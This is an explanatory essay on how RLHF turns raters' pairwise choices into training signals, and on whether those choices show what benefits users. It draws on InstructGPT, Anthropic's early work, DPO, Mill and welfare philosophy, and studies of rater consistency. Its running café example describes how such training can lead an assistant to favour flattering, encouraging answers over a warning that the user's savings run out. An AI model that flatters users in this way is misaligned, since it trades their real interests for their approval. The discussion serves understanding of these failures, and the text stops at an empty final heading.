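# Pairwise rater judgments as evidence of what benefits the users of an AI

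## How raters' comparisons become a training signal

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next word of a text. At that stage it can continue a document fluently, but it does not reliably follow instructions or answer the question a person meant to ask, so its developer trains it further. Much of this later training has relied on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater, usually paid, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) converts raters' choices into a numerical score, then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Developers do this because they want the assistant to help its users, the people it serves once training is finished. Showing that the responses raters pick also benefit users, in the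 sense of making their lives or tasks go better, requires a further argument that the procedure does not provide.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user with limited savings asks an assistant whether to quit a job and open a café, and attaches a business plan that omits rent. The assistant generates two responses. Response A is warm, praises the plan and lists next steps. Response B is shorter and shows that, with rent included, the money runs out in month five. A rater reads both and picks A after a minute and a half.

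For training, each comparison is reduced to the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. This leaves out the rater's reasons and most of the information about how strong the preference was. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the procedure at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Raters could mark how strongly they preferred one response, but the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest mark and weighted the rest equally. Among the comparisons they kept, a mild preference therefore counted as much as an emphatic one.

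*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate demonstrations that raters had written, using about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, raters ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking gives a comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, which should be higher for the response that raters would choose.

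In the last stage, InstructGPT answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters labelled nothing at this point, so InstructGPT was trained towards whatever the reward model had learned from their earlier choices. If the café rater's choice was typical, warm answers with lists of next steps scored higher than short ones with bad news.

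### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of the two responses. Then

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. We can also use the rule to infer the gap between scores from observed choices. If 70% of raters choose response A in the café case, then $\exp(r_A - r_B) = 0.7/0.3$, so the gap $r_A - r_B$ is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A split of 90 to 10 would give a gap of about 2.2.

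Most InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater because of cost, so the reward model has to combine evidence from many similar pairs. For each recorded choice, the penalty is $-\ln$ of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice, and training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. Each choice shifts the score gap only slightly, but over a large batch of café-like pairs in which the A-like response wins 70% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the gap is 0.85.

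Only the difference between two responses' scores is meaningful. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every response's score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Scores of 0.85 and 0 describe the café pair just as well as scores of 100.85 and 100, so no particular score means that a response is good enough. Nathan Lambert likewise observes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer in the data is often only better than the alternative shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

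The formula also contains no term for benefit. Its only inputs are two scores, which depend entirely on which responses people picked. The gap would be 0.85 whether the seventy raters checked the café plan and found it sound or enjoyed the praise and never noticed that the rent was missing. If response B would have protected the user's savings, that affects the scores only to the extent that it changed raters' choices.

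A reward model can be very accurate, but only about which responses raters would choose. Bai and colleagues checked their model's predicted probabilities against choices it had not trained on, and found that a model trained on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. When the scores implied that raters would pick a response 70% of the time, they picked it about that often. Calibration was slightly worse when the training data also covered harmful requests, and the scores became less trustworthy at the high end. The researchers then used the score directly as the reward, which trained the AI to produce more of what raters would probably choose. They write that there was "no good reason" to do this except that earlier work had done it and it was simple, and they thought a heavier penalty for bad responses might work better.

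### Training against the score

Developers do not normally let the assistant chase the score without restraint. They subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's behaviour drifts from that of the model it started as, because the reward model has seen only responses of roughly the starting kind and may misjudge others. A number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. For this trade-off there is an exact ideal solution, which Rafailov and colleagues set out. Applied to two responses to one prompt, it becomes

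$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probabilities with which the starting model produces each response and $\pi$ gives those of the trained one.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write response A and response B. With $\beta$ at 1, the gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by 7/3, so the trained assistant writes A 70% of the time, as often as raters chose it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. The assistant then almost always writes A, and users almost never see the warning about the money that three in ten raters preferred. Real training runs may not shift the odds this far, but Bai and colleagues set their penalty weight at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

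Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the assistant directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but scores each response by how much training has changed the assistant's probability of producing it. Because the formula is the same, this method also doesn't measure whether a response benefits the user.

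### Who the raters are and what they are asked

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates' rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35.

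These raters read prompts that OpenAI's customers had submitted, along with some that raters had written. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and to skip the prompt if that was too unclear. Raters were to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In the evaluation instructions, being helpful means following the user's intention and helping with the task, which includes writing clearly, not rambling, and answering the question the user meant to ask even if they asked it badly. A café rater could defend either choice in these terms, because response A helps with the project the user described and response B answers the question.

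At Anthropic, the raters wrote the prompts themselves. They chatted with the model about anything they liked, saw two responses at each turn, chose the "more helpful and honest" one and continued the conversation from it. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and the rest from Upwork. Early in the project, about 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters decide what "helpful" means. They told raters that lying isn't helpful, and their longer instructions warned about invented statistics and web links, but they did not expect much fact-checking. The café rater's minute and a half is an invented figure, but Mechanical Turk did pay by the task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge encouraged quicker conversations.

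OpenAI and Anthropic arguably asked their raters for different things. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) interprets OpenAI's raters as extending the researchers' judgment to cases the researchers have no time to decide, and Anthropic's raters as supplying independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful. The difference affects what a rater's choice reveals about benefit to the user. Raters who are extending the researchers' judgment should pick response A if they expect the researchers to favour it, even if they believe response B is better for the user. Coyne adds that a rater told only to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal view. He suspects that this confusion explains some of the low agreement that researchers report.

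### How often early raters agreed

Among the InstructGPT raters who produced training data, two people judging the same responses agreed 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Raters in a separate group, whose choices OpenAI kept out of training, agreed 77.3% of the time, give or take 1.3 points. The second group came from the same suppliers but had not taken the screening test, so screening does not account for the level of agreement. The reward models predicted raters' choices about as well as another rater would, with 72.4% accuracy for raters whose data was used in training and 69.6% for raters whose data was not.

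Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time. Two raters judging the café pair, with its 70–30 split, would agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3). If every pair split raters in the same proportion, that split would have to be about 84–16 to produce 73% agreement. The typical InstructGPT comparison was therefore rather less contested than the café one, though far from unanimous.

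Bai and colleagues report a lower number, about 63%, and call it poor. Their figure measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the raters on roughly 320 comparisons, whereas OpenAI's figures measure agreement among raters. The researchers also suspected that their sample was unrepresentative, since their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Comparing the two papers therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's raters were better.

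Another result from the Anthropic paper is probably more relevant to later systems. As responses improved over the project, the final reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 74% on the earliest data to 70% and then 67% on the latest. Raters who brought up difficult topics also tended to get lower agreement from colleagues who reviewed their choices. Choosing between two competent answers is harder than choosing between a competent answer and a muddled one, and raters comparing today's assistants mostly face the harder choice. There is therefore no strong reason to expect current rates to match those from 2022.

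A high rate of agreement between raters doesn't show that each rater would make the same choice twice. It also doesn't show that their choice is right, because ten raters can agree perfectly if they all miss that a budget leaves out rent.

### What part comparisons play now

Developers no longer rely on human choices alone at this stage of training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, notes that developers now often add synthetic data, here meaning text that a model generates from a written specification or "constitution" of how the assistant should behave. It adds that human feedback nevertheless "continues to play a central role". The remark is background in a paper about something else and comes without figures, but two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. Coyne likewise calls RLHF the dominant method for fitting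 models to human preferences, and describes AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the person doing the ranking, as a major new trend because it costs less and scales more easily.

For some tasks, developers can build the pairs automatically, by matching a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one or by using code to check whether a response followed a formatting rule. A person or a model still has to judge responses to questions without a known correct answer, such as whether to open a café.

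Lambert writes in a book chapter that, as of 2026, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known. Many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting human comparisons because of the expense (he puts a small contract at around $500,000), while professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. Some companies also gather comparisons from their own users by showing two responses side by side in the product, though they may use these only to evaluate models, not train them. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, the lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert adds that because commercial RLHF is closed, outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects the instructions its raters received.

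## When a preference is evidence of what is good for someone

Philosophers have long argued about whether we can infer what is good for people from what they want. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), used this inference to argue that happiness is worth having for its own sake. He wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that in the same way "the sole evidence" that something is desirable is that people do desire it. Developers who treat a rater's choice as a sign of benefit to the user add a step to this inference, because they infer what is good for one person from what another person prefers.

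### From desired to desirable

In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) argues that Mill made an obvious mistake in treating "desirable" like "visible". "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what people ought to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. Someone can therefore want a thing that isn't good, and Moore points out that we talk of bad desires without confusion. He adds that Mill himself calls some objects of desire better and nobler than others, which would make little sense if wanting a thing were enough to make it good.

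This refutes the claim that wanting a thing proves it good, but not Mill's claim that desire is evidence, since evidence can mislead. Orsi's *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good* draws on several scholars to reconstruct Mill's argument on that basis. When we desire something, it appears good to us in some way. How things appear is normally some evidence of how they are, although other evidence may outweigh it. Desiring a thing therefore gives us some reason to believe that it is desirable.

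Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, compares desire with seeing a colour. If a tomato looks red, that is evidence that it is red, even though odd lighting could produce the same look. He thinks the evidence is what the experience presents, the redness or the goodness, and not the mere fact of having the experience. He also holds that the experience remains some evidence even when there is other evidence against it.

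Millgram (2000) reads Mill differently in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, arguing that "desirable" and "desired" mean the same thing at the point where a chain of justification ends, which makes the step from one to the other a tautology. Orsi admits that the evidential reading does not support Mill's word "sole". Even if nobody felt averse to destroying trees for fun, there might be other evidence that it was undesirable. Likewise, we can learn that the café user's money will run out in month five without asking what anyone prefers.

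If Sayre-McCord is right about where the evidence lies, training records lose an important part of it by leaving out the rater's reasons. The record is the same whether a rater preferred response A for its kindness or because they wrongly believed that its plan covered every cost.

Mill also gives reasons to discount some choices. He says that people can keep pursuing something from habit after they stop desiring it for itself, and that what comes from habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". On Orsi's reading of Mill, people can also choose a lesser pleasure over one they consider better, finding the lesser one more attractive at that moment without judging it to be better. A rater on the two-hundredth pair of the day could pick the longer answer from habit, or the more flattering one on impulse, and either choice would be weak evidence of which answer the rater thinks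 is better.

### Mill's competent judges

Earlier, in chapter 2, Mill proposes a more demanding test for ranking pleasures. If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one of them, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it, that one is more desirable. If these people disagree, the majority decides. Mill calls them the only competent judges because anyone else knows just one side of the comparison.

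A rater may seem to pass this test, having read both responses. For some requests, reading is most of what the user wanted to do. Someone who asks for a joke or a bedtime story gets much of the benefit on the page, and a rater who reads two jokes has tried both in roughly the way the user would. (The rater may still have a different sense of humour.)

The café user needs advice that works in practice. Our rater knows how it feels to read praise and to read bad news about rent, and can judge which response is clearer. But the rater has not followed either piece of advice, and does not find out in month five whether the money lasted. The rater may still discover the missing rent by working through the sums, but Mill's test doesn't require that check. Computer code is an intermediate case, because a rater could run both programs and would then know considerably more than one who had only read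 them.

Even the user could not pass Mill's test for the café decision, because nobody can both keep a job and quit it to open a café, then compare the two lives. The closest available judges are people who have made similar decisions and seen how they turned out. Their experience is relevant only if their circumstances resemble the user's.

### Constituting a benefit and indicating one

"Welfare" and "well-being" here mean how well someone's life goes for them. A preference could matter to a person's welfare in two ways. Satisfying it might itself make the person better off, or the preference might only be evidence of what would make them better off, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* uses this distinction to separate theories on which satisfying preferences constitutes welfare from approaches on which preferences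 merely provide evidence about it.

If satisfying any preference made people better off, the café user who prefers response A would benefit from getting it, even if the preference depended on a mistake about rent. Defenders of informed preferences avoid this result by counting only what the person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. However, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize economists' attempts to find such corrected preferences.

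Neither version gives a rater's preference direct importance. If satisfying preferences is what makes the user better off, the relevant preferences are the user's, and the rater's choice is at most evidence of them. So whichever theory of welfare is true, a developer who wants to infer benefit from raters' choices needs an account of when preferences are good evidence.

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) defend welfare economics, which assesses policies partly by what people are willing to pay for. They accept that welfare is not simply preference satisfaction, because people sometimes prefer things for unselfish reasons and false beliefs can make them prefer what is worse for them. On their evidential view, people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them when they are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges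 of what will serve those interests.

Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out Hausman's later version, which has three conditions:

- **Information:** the chooser has true beliefs about the available options.
- **Competence:** the chooser can evaluate what is conducive to their own well-being.
- **Self-interest:** the choice aims at the chooser's own well-being.

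Hersch's examples show how a choice can fail to be good evidence of what benefits the chooser. A person who doesn't know that a drink contains arsenic may choose it without wanting to die. A smoker may correctly judge that quitting would be better but keep smoking through weakness of will. A slightly hungry person who gives a sandwich to a starving stranger may understand the options perfectly but isn't trying to improve their own well-being, so we can't conclude that giving it away was good for them.

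We need some idea of what is good for people to tell whether the conditions hold, which is awkward for an account meant to work without a theory of well-being. Hausman therefore relies on platitudes, claims so widely accepted that they don't depend on any particular theory. One example is that illness makes people worse off. In the café case, we can say that unexpectedly losing one's savings is bad for most people without first deciding whether a good life consists in pleasure, achievement or satisfied preferences.

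Hersch notices that if we can learn what is good for people from platitudes, we could consult the platitudes directly and ignore people's choices. His charitable answer is that we can use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, then trust their choices in similar situations that no platitude covers. A developer could similarly test raters on pairs with a known answer, then rely on the successful raters where nobody knows the answer. This works only if the two sets of pairs are alike in the ways that matter. For example, a rater who can spot a missing rent payment is not obviously qualified to advise a stranger on whether to leave a secure job.

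Hersch's main criticism would apply even if all three conditions held. Other measures of well-being, such as surveys of life satisfaction, have their own conditions, and we may know from platitudes that those hold too. When two measures meet their conditions but disagree, the evidential view gives no reason to favour preferences. Hersch takes an example from research on colonoscopy patients, whose preferences were almost uncorrelated with the length of the procedure (0.03) but fairly strongly correlated (0.67) with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Someone could therefore prefer a longer procedure with a less painful ending, even though it involved more pain in total. A measure that adds up pain from moment to moment would rank the shorter one as better.

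Sarch (2015) makes a related complaint in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, arguing that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or in some other sense the best evidence we have. Preferences can still be some evidence of benefit despite these criticisms, but a developer can't dismiss a conflicting measure, such as what happened to the user's savings, just because preferences also count.

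### Choosing for someone else

Paid raters don't meet the self-interest condition because of how developers design the task. The café rater receives the same payment whichever response wins and has no stake in the user's savings. OpenAI asked its raters to work out what the writer of each prompt wanted, so a rater who picked the response that was better for themselves, perhaps because it was quicker to check, would have been doing the job badly.

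Hausman and McPherson's conditions therefore don't justify treating a rater's choice as evidence in the way they might for a shopper's. At most, the rater's choice expresses a judgment about what is good for somebody else. Such judgments can be excellent evidence. We trust a doctor's choice of treatment, although the doctor won't take the medicine, because the doctor has examined the patient, has relevant training and is trying to help. For a rater, we would have to ask whether the choice is a sincere answer to the question, what the rater knows about the user, and how well the rater can tell which response will help.

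Comparisons by Anthropic's early raters are harder to classify because the raters wrote their own prompts. A rater with a real decision to make could have asked about it and chosen the answer that seemed best for them personally, but one who pretended to be opening a café to keep a paid conversation going had no savings at risk. A user who compares two responses in a product is more likely to meet the self-interest condition, provided that the question matters to them and they are trying to choose the more useful answer. They might still lack information or judge badly.

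### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

"Preference" can mean several things. A stated preference is what people say they want when asked in general terms. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from what people do, such as accepting a suggestion, reacting to an answer or coming back the next day. A reflective preference is what people would endorse after thinking the matter over with the relevant facts.

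The café user could have all three kinds of preference at once, each slightly different. In a survey, the user says that an assistant should always be honest about business ideas. This is a stated preference, but it doesn't specify how much bad news the user wants or how gently it should be given. The user then gives response A a thumbs-up and returns for help with the menu, from which an observer might infer a revealed preference for encouragement. After seeing the rent figures and thinking for a week, the user would endorse an answer that began with response B's warning and kept some of response A's practical steps. Neither response exactly matches this reflective preference.

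Each kind of preference has to be inferred differently. When people state a preference, they can misdescribe what they want or give a general answer that doesn't settle the case at hand. Behaviour reveals a preference only under assumptions about what the person believed, since someone who unknowingly drinks arsenic has not revealed a preference for poison. As Mill's remark about habit suggests, a user may also return to an assistant only because it is already open in the browser. Reflective preferences are what a person would prefer after reflection, so they can't be observed directly, and even a user who has thought for a week may have missed a fact.

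A pairwise comparison records the choice of a rater, who is responding to instructions, pay and perhaps a time limit as well as to the two texts. It looks like a revealed preference because it is a choice, but it is not a stated, revealed or reflective preference of the user. To infer any of these from the rater's choice, a developer has to assume that the rater can predict the user's preferences.

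### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether raters are trying to make that prediction depends on how developers intend to use the raters' choices. Coyne finds two roles for these choices at OpenAI and Anthropic, extending the designers' judgment and supplying independent evidence. He also describes a third role, authority, in which raters are entitled to help decide how the system should behave because of whom they represent. He compares these raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give designers a reason to act whether or not they are correct.

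Within the evidence role, Coyne distinguishes raters who provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a medicine dose is right, from raters who provide evidence about a community's views, such as whether people find an expression offensive. The table shows what he thinks this distinction implies for the design of a rating project.

| Role of the raters | Whom to choose | How to check them | What to do about disagreement |
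|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare their answers with the designers' | Treat it as noise; designers may overrule raters |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or good judgment | Look for agreement among raters | Taking the majority's answer may be defensible |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Don't expect agreement, with one another or with designers | Keep the proportions, since the split is part of the finding |
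| Authority | A random, representative group | Don't expect agreement, with one another or with designers | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

The wording of the instructions to raters also matters. Coyne associates "Which best fits company policy?" with extension, and a question that begins "Given what you know" with evidence. Asking whether the system should be able to produce a certain output invites raters to exercise authority. Many real instructions, including those that simply ask whether something is offensive, could fit any of the three.

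Only the evidence role gives a developer a direct reason to believe that the chosen response benefits the user. If the café rater acts as an extension of the designers and correctly predicts that they would favour response A, the developer learns only what it could have learned by asking the designers. If the rater exercises legitimate authority, the developer may have a duty to respect the choice, but a group can have the right to decide and still decide badly. Coyne thinks that a company's ownership of its system favours extension for matters of style and helpfulness. Even if Coyne is right about who may decide how an assistant talks to people, it doesn't follow that those people are better off.

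If researchers mainly want users to benefit, raters can provide evidence of benefit while carrying out the researchers' wishes. Coyne allows that designers may want their system to follow a standard independent of their own opinions, in which case they should choose raters who are good at detecting that standard. If this was what OpenAI's researchers wanted, they had little reason to prefer raters who agreed with them, unless they believed they were good judges of what benefits users. But they screened raters partly for such agreement, and wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

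A crowd is wise only under certain conditions. The usual mathematical support is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites in discussing why more raters might provide stronger evidence. If each of $n$ raters (an odd number) independently has a probability $p$ of choosing the better response, the majority is right with probability

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

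In the café pair, 70% of raters choose response A. If A is better for the user, $p$ is 0.7, and a majority is right 78% of the time with three raters and 92% of the time with eleven. If B is better, $p$ is 0.3, and a majority of eleven is right only 8% of the time. Adding raters makes the developer more certain of what raters tend to choose. This helps if raters tend to be right and does harm if they don't, and the developer can't determine which is the case by counting votes.

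A better choice of raters could raise $p$ itself. Coyne says only evidence about facts calls for raters with the relevant knowledge. For the café plan, those might be people who have run a small business. A representative sample of the public would be a better source on how people in general like to receive bad news.

### The argument in four premises

For a rater's choice to be evidence that the chosen response does the user more good, several things have to be true. We can write them as premises:

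1. **The choice records a judgment that the rater holds.** The rater thinks that the chosen response is better, and would not have picked the other one a few minutes later or under slightly different wording.
2. **That judgment tracks what helps.** The response that the rater thinks is better is the one that would in fact do more for the task as the rater understands it.
3. **The rater can judge for the user.** The response that would do more for the task so understood is also the one that this user, with their own aims and circumstances, would approve of.
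4. **What the user would approve of is what benefits the user.** The approved response makes the user's life or task go better.

If all four hold for a given pair, the chosen response benefits the user more. In practice each premise holds for some pairs and fails for others, so the evidence is a matter of degree. As an illustration, suppose that each step leads to the correct response 90% of the time and that mistakes at different steps are independent. With only two responses, a second mistake reverses the first. The probability that the rater's choice matches the more beneficial response is then

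$$\frac{1 + (2 \times 0.9 - 1)^4}{2} \approx 0.70$$

If each step has an 80% chance of holding, the probability falls to about 56%, barely better than chance. So a choice can be weak evidence even when each premise is usually true.

Mistakes at different steps may not be independent, because the same feature of a response can mislead both rater and user. Suppose the café rater sincerely prefers response A and would choose it again tomorrow. Response B would do more for the task, so premise 2 fails. The user also enjoys the praise, hasn't noticed the missing rent, and approves of A, so premises 3 and 4 fail as well. A developer who checked the rater's choice against the user's thumbs-up would find that they agreed and might conclude that the rating process was working. To discover the problem, the developer would need evidence that didn't depend on approval, such as the rent figures or the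 user's bank balance in month five. Relying on such evidence means accepting that the user approved of something that was bad for them, which can sound paternalistic.

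## Whether a quick comparison records a settled judgment

The café rater picked response A after a minute and a half. Premise 1 holds if the rater would make the same choice after a second reading or a slight rewording of the task. Developers can rarely check this from training data, which usually contain only one choice per comparison, made by one rater on one occasion. Researchers have therefore watched how raters read and asked people the same question twice.

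### How raters read two responses

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents PreferRead, a dataset of what raters look at before they choose. The researchers took 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's early helpfulness comparisons and recruited 300 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person received $3 for completing a tutorial and judging ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. The interface blurred each word until the participant moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers log which words each person uncovered and for how long.

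Participants reread something in 54% of trials. They reread the response they chose 38.4% of the time and the one they rejected 25.4% of the time. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check before submitting. Such a check could catch a flaw in the chosen response, but it wouldn't reveal that the other response was better than it first seemed.

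Many participants also decided before they had finished reading. The responses averaged 130 to 140 words, and participants skipped an average of about 22 words of the rejected response and 16 of the chosen one, mostly near the end. Some of this skipping is harmless, because readers don't need to dwell on "a" or "the" and can sometimes tell from the first line that a response has misunderstood the question. But if response B mentioned the rent only in its last sentence, a rater who stopped early would miss the warning and just compare a warm answer with a dull one.

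Skimming was not associated with disagreement. Participants who agreed with each other had uncovered 58% of the words, compared with 57% for those who disagreed. This is somewhat reassuring, but raters who all skip the same ending can also agree.

Haste doesn't explain the disagreements either. Participants who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315, a difference of about six seconds at most over a typical pair of responses. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, although rereading in general was more common among participants who agreed. These are correlations, and the times come from an unusual interface that some people in a pilot study said slowed them down.

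*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points to a likely explanation from psychology, where experiments have found that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Drift-diffusion models describe a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy impressions favouring one option or the other, until one side reaches a threshold. The decision comes quickly when one response is much better, because most impressions favour it, but when the two are close the impressions partly cancel out, so the decision is slower and harder to predict. On this account, raters read slowly because the responses are close in quality, and telling them to take their time would not change that.

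Some much slower judgments have also been unstable. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate-level researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when a single model had written all the answers. In a separate test of human judges, verdicts on about a third of the pairs from complex tasks changed when the two answers swapped places. Judges could also call two answers equal, so some of these changes were probably between a preference and a tie.

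### Asking the same people again

The most direct test of premise 1 is to have people judge the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, as part of a study of whether people prefer answers that draw on an assistant's memory of them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

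When raters repeated 75 comparisons, they preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They chose the same answer in 34 of the 46 comparisons (74%) where they had originally called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

With 75 comparisons, the margin of error runs from roughly 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because only ten people took part. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also say that two answers were "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been switches to that answer. The participants were users reading answers to their own questions, and they probably cared more than a paid rater would about a stranger's question.

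Even taken at face value, the 68% is less alarming than it sounds. Leave ties aside, and suppose that each person has a usual preference about each pair and follows it with probability $q$ on any occasion. The probability of making the same choice twice is then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.68 when $q$ is 0.8. A group that repeats 68% of its choices could therefore consist of people who follow their usual preference four times out of five. In the earlier illustration, where a second mistake reverses the first, four steps that were each 90% reliable led to the more beneficial response about 70% of the time. If the first step is only 80% reliable, the figure becomes (1 + 0.6 × 0.8³)/2, or about 65%. Since a coin toss would score 50%, instability of this size weakens a rater's choice as evidence but leaves most of its value.

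People can be more consistent than this when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), participants rated how similar two responses were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay, in the opposite order. Different participants agreed only moderately about similarity of meaning (a correlation of 0.445), so raters can be individually consistent and still disagree with each other. But similarity is probably easier to judge than which answer is better, because it doesn't require weighing one virtue against another.

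### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether raters have preferences before working out how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. People who have no opinion often give one anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

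Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. They illustrate these with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored replies from language models.

- **Non-attitude:** the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it. One participant saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.
- **Constructed preference:** the person forms a preference while answering, from whatever considerations stand out. Another participant scored a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.
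- **Measurement artifact:** the answer reflects a fault in the task or in how the person carried it out. One participant gave 47 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and 1 to the same reply on another occasion. The 47 suggests that they hadn't read it.
- **Genuine preference:** the answer reflects the person's values or tastes. It tends to stay the same over time and across different wordings, to fit their related views and to predict what they do.

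A genuine preference can still be partly unformed. Ghafouri and colleagues classify one participant's preference this way. The participant gave inconsistent scores, 63 and 85, to a reply that agreed with a political statement.

Researchers found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical prompt and reply, from the same model, at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as genuine. These proportions don't measure how common each type is among all raters' answers, because the researchers looked only at cases where the scores conflicted. The classification also depended heavily on the subject matter. The researchers could not think of any plausible preference about a reply to a greeting, so they classified conflicting scores for greetings as non-attitudes. They also do not report matching the earlier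 conversation, and a stock reply may come across differently after a long exchange than at the start of one.

It is also unclear how often scores conflict in PRISM. In the main analysis, scores conflict in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (19.9%), but in a robustness check with the same similarity cutoff, they conflict in 54.9% of nearly 44,000 pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset about harm to test how much people's ratings change when a request is reworded. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts, many of them deliberately borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to ask for the same thing in different words. A participant's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

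The subject made a large difference to how consistent the ratings were. Only 5% of participants gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. For two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did, and one participant rated the first request 100 and the second 0. But some participants may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests. The two requests received average ratings of 80 and 65, so the group found one worse, and a single researcher had decided that they were equivalent.

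### What filtering changed

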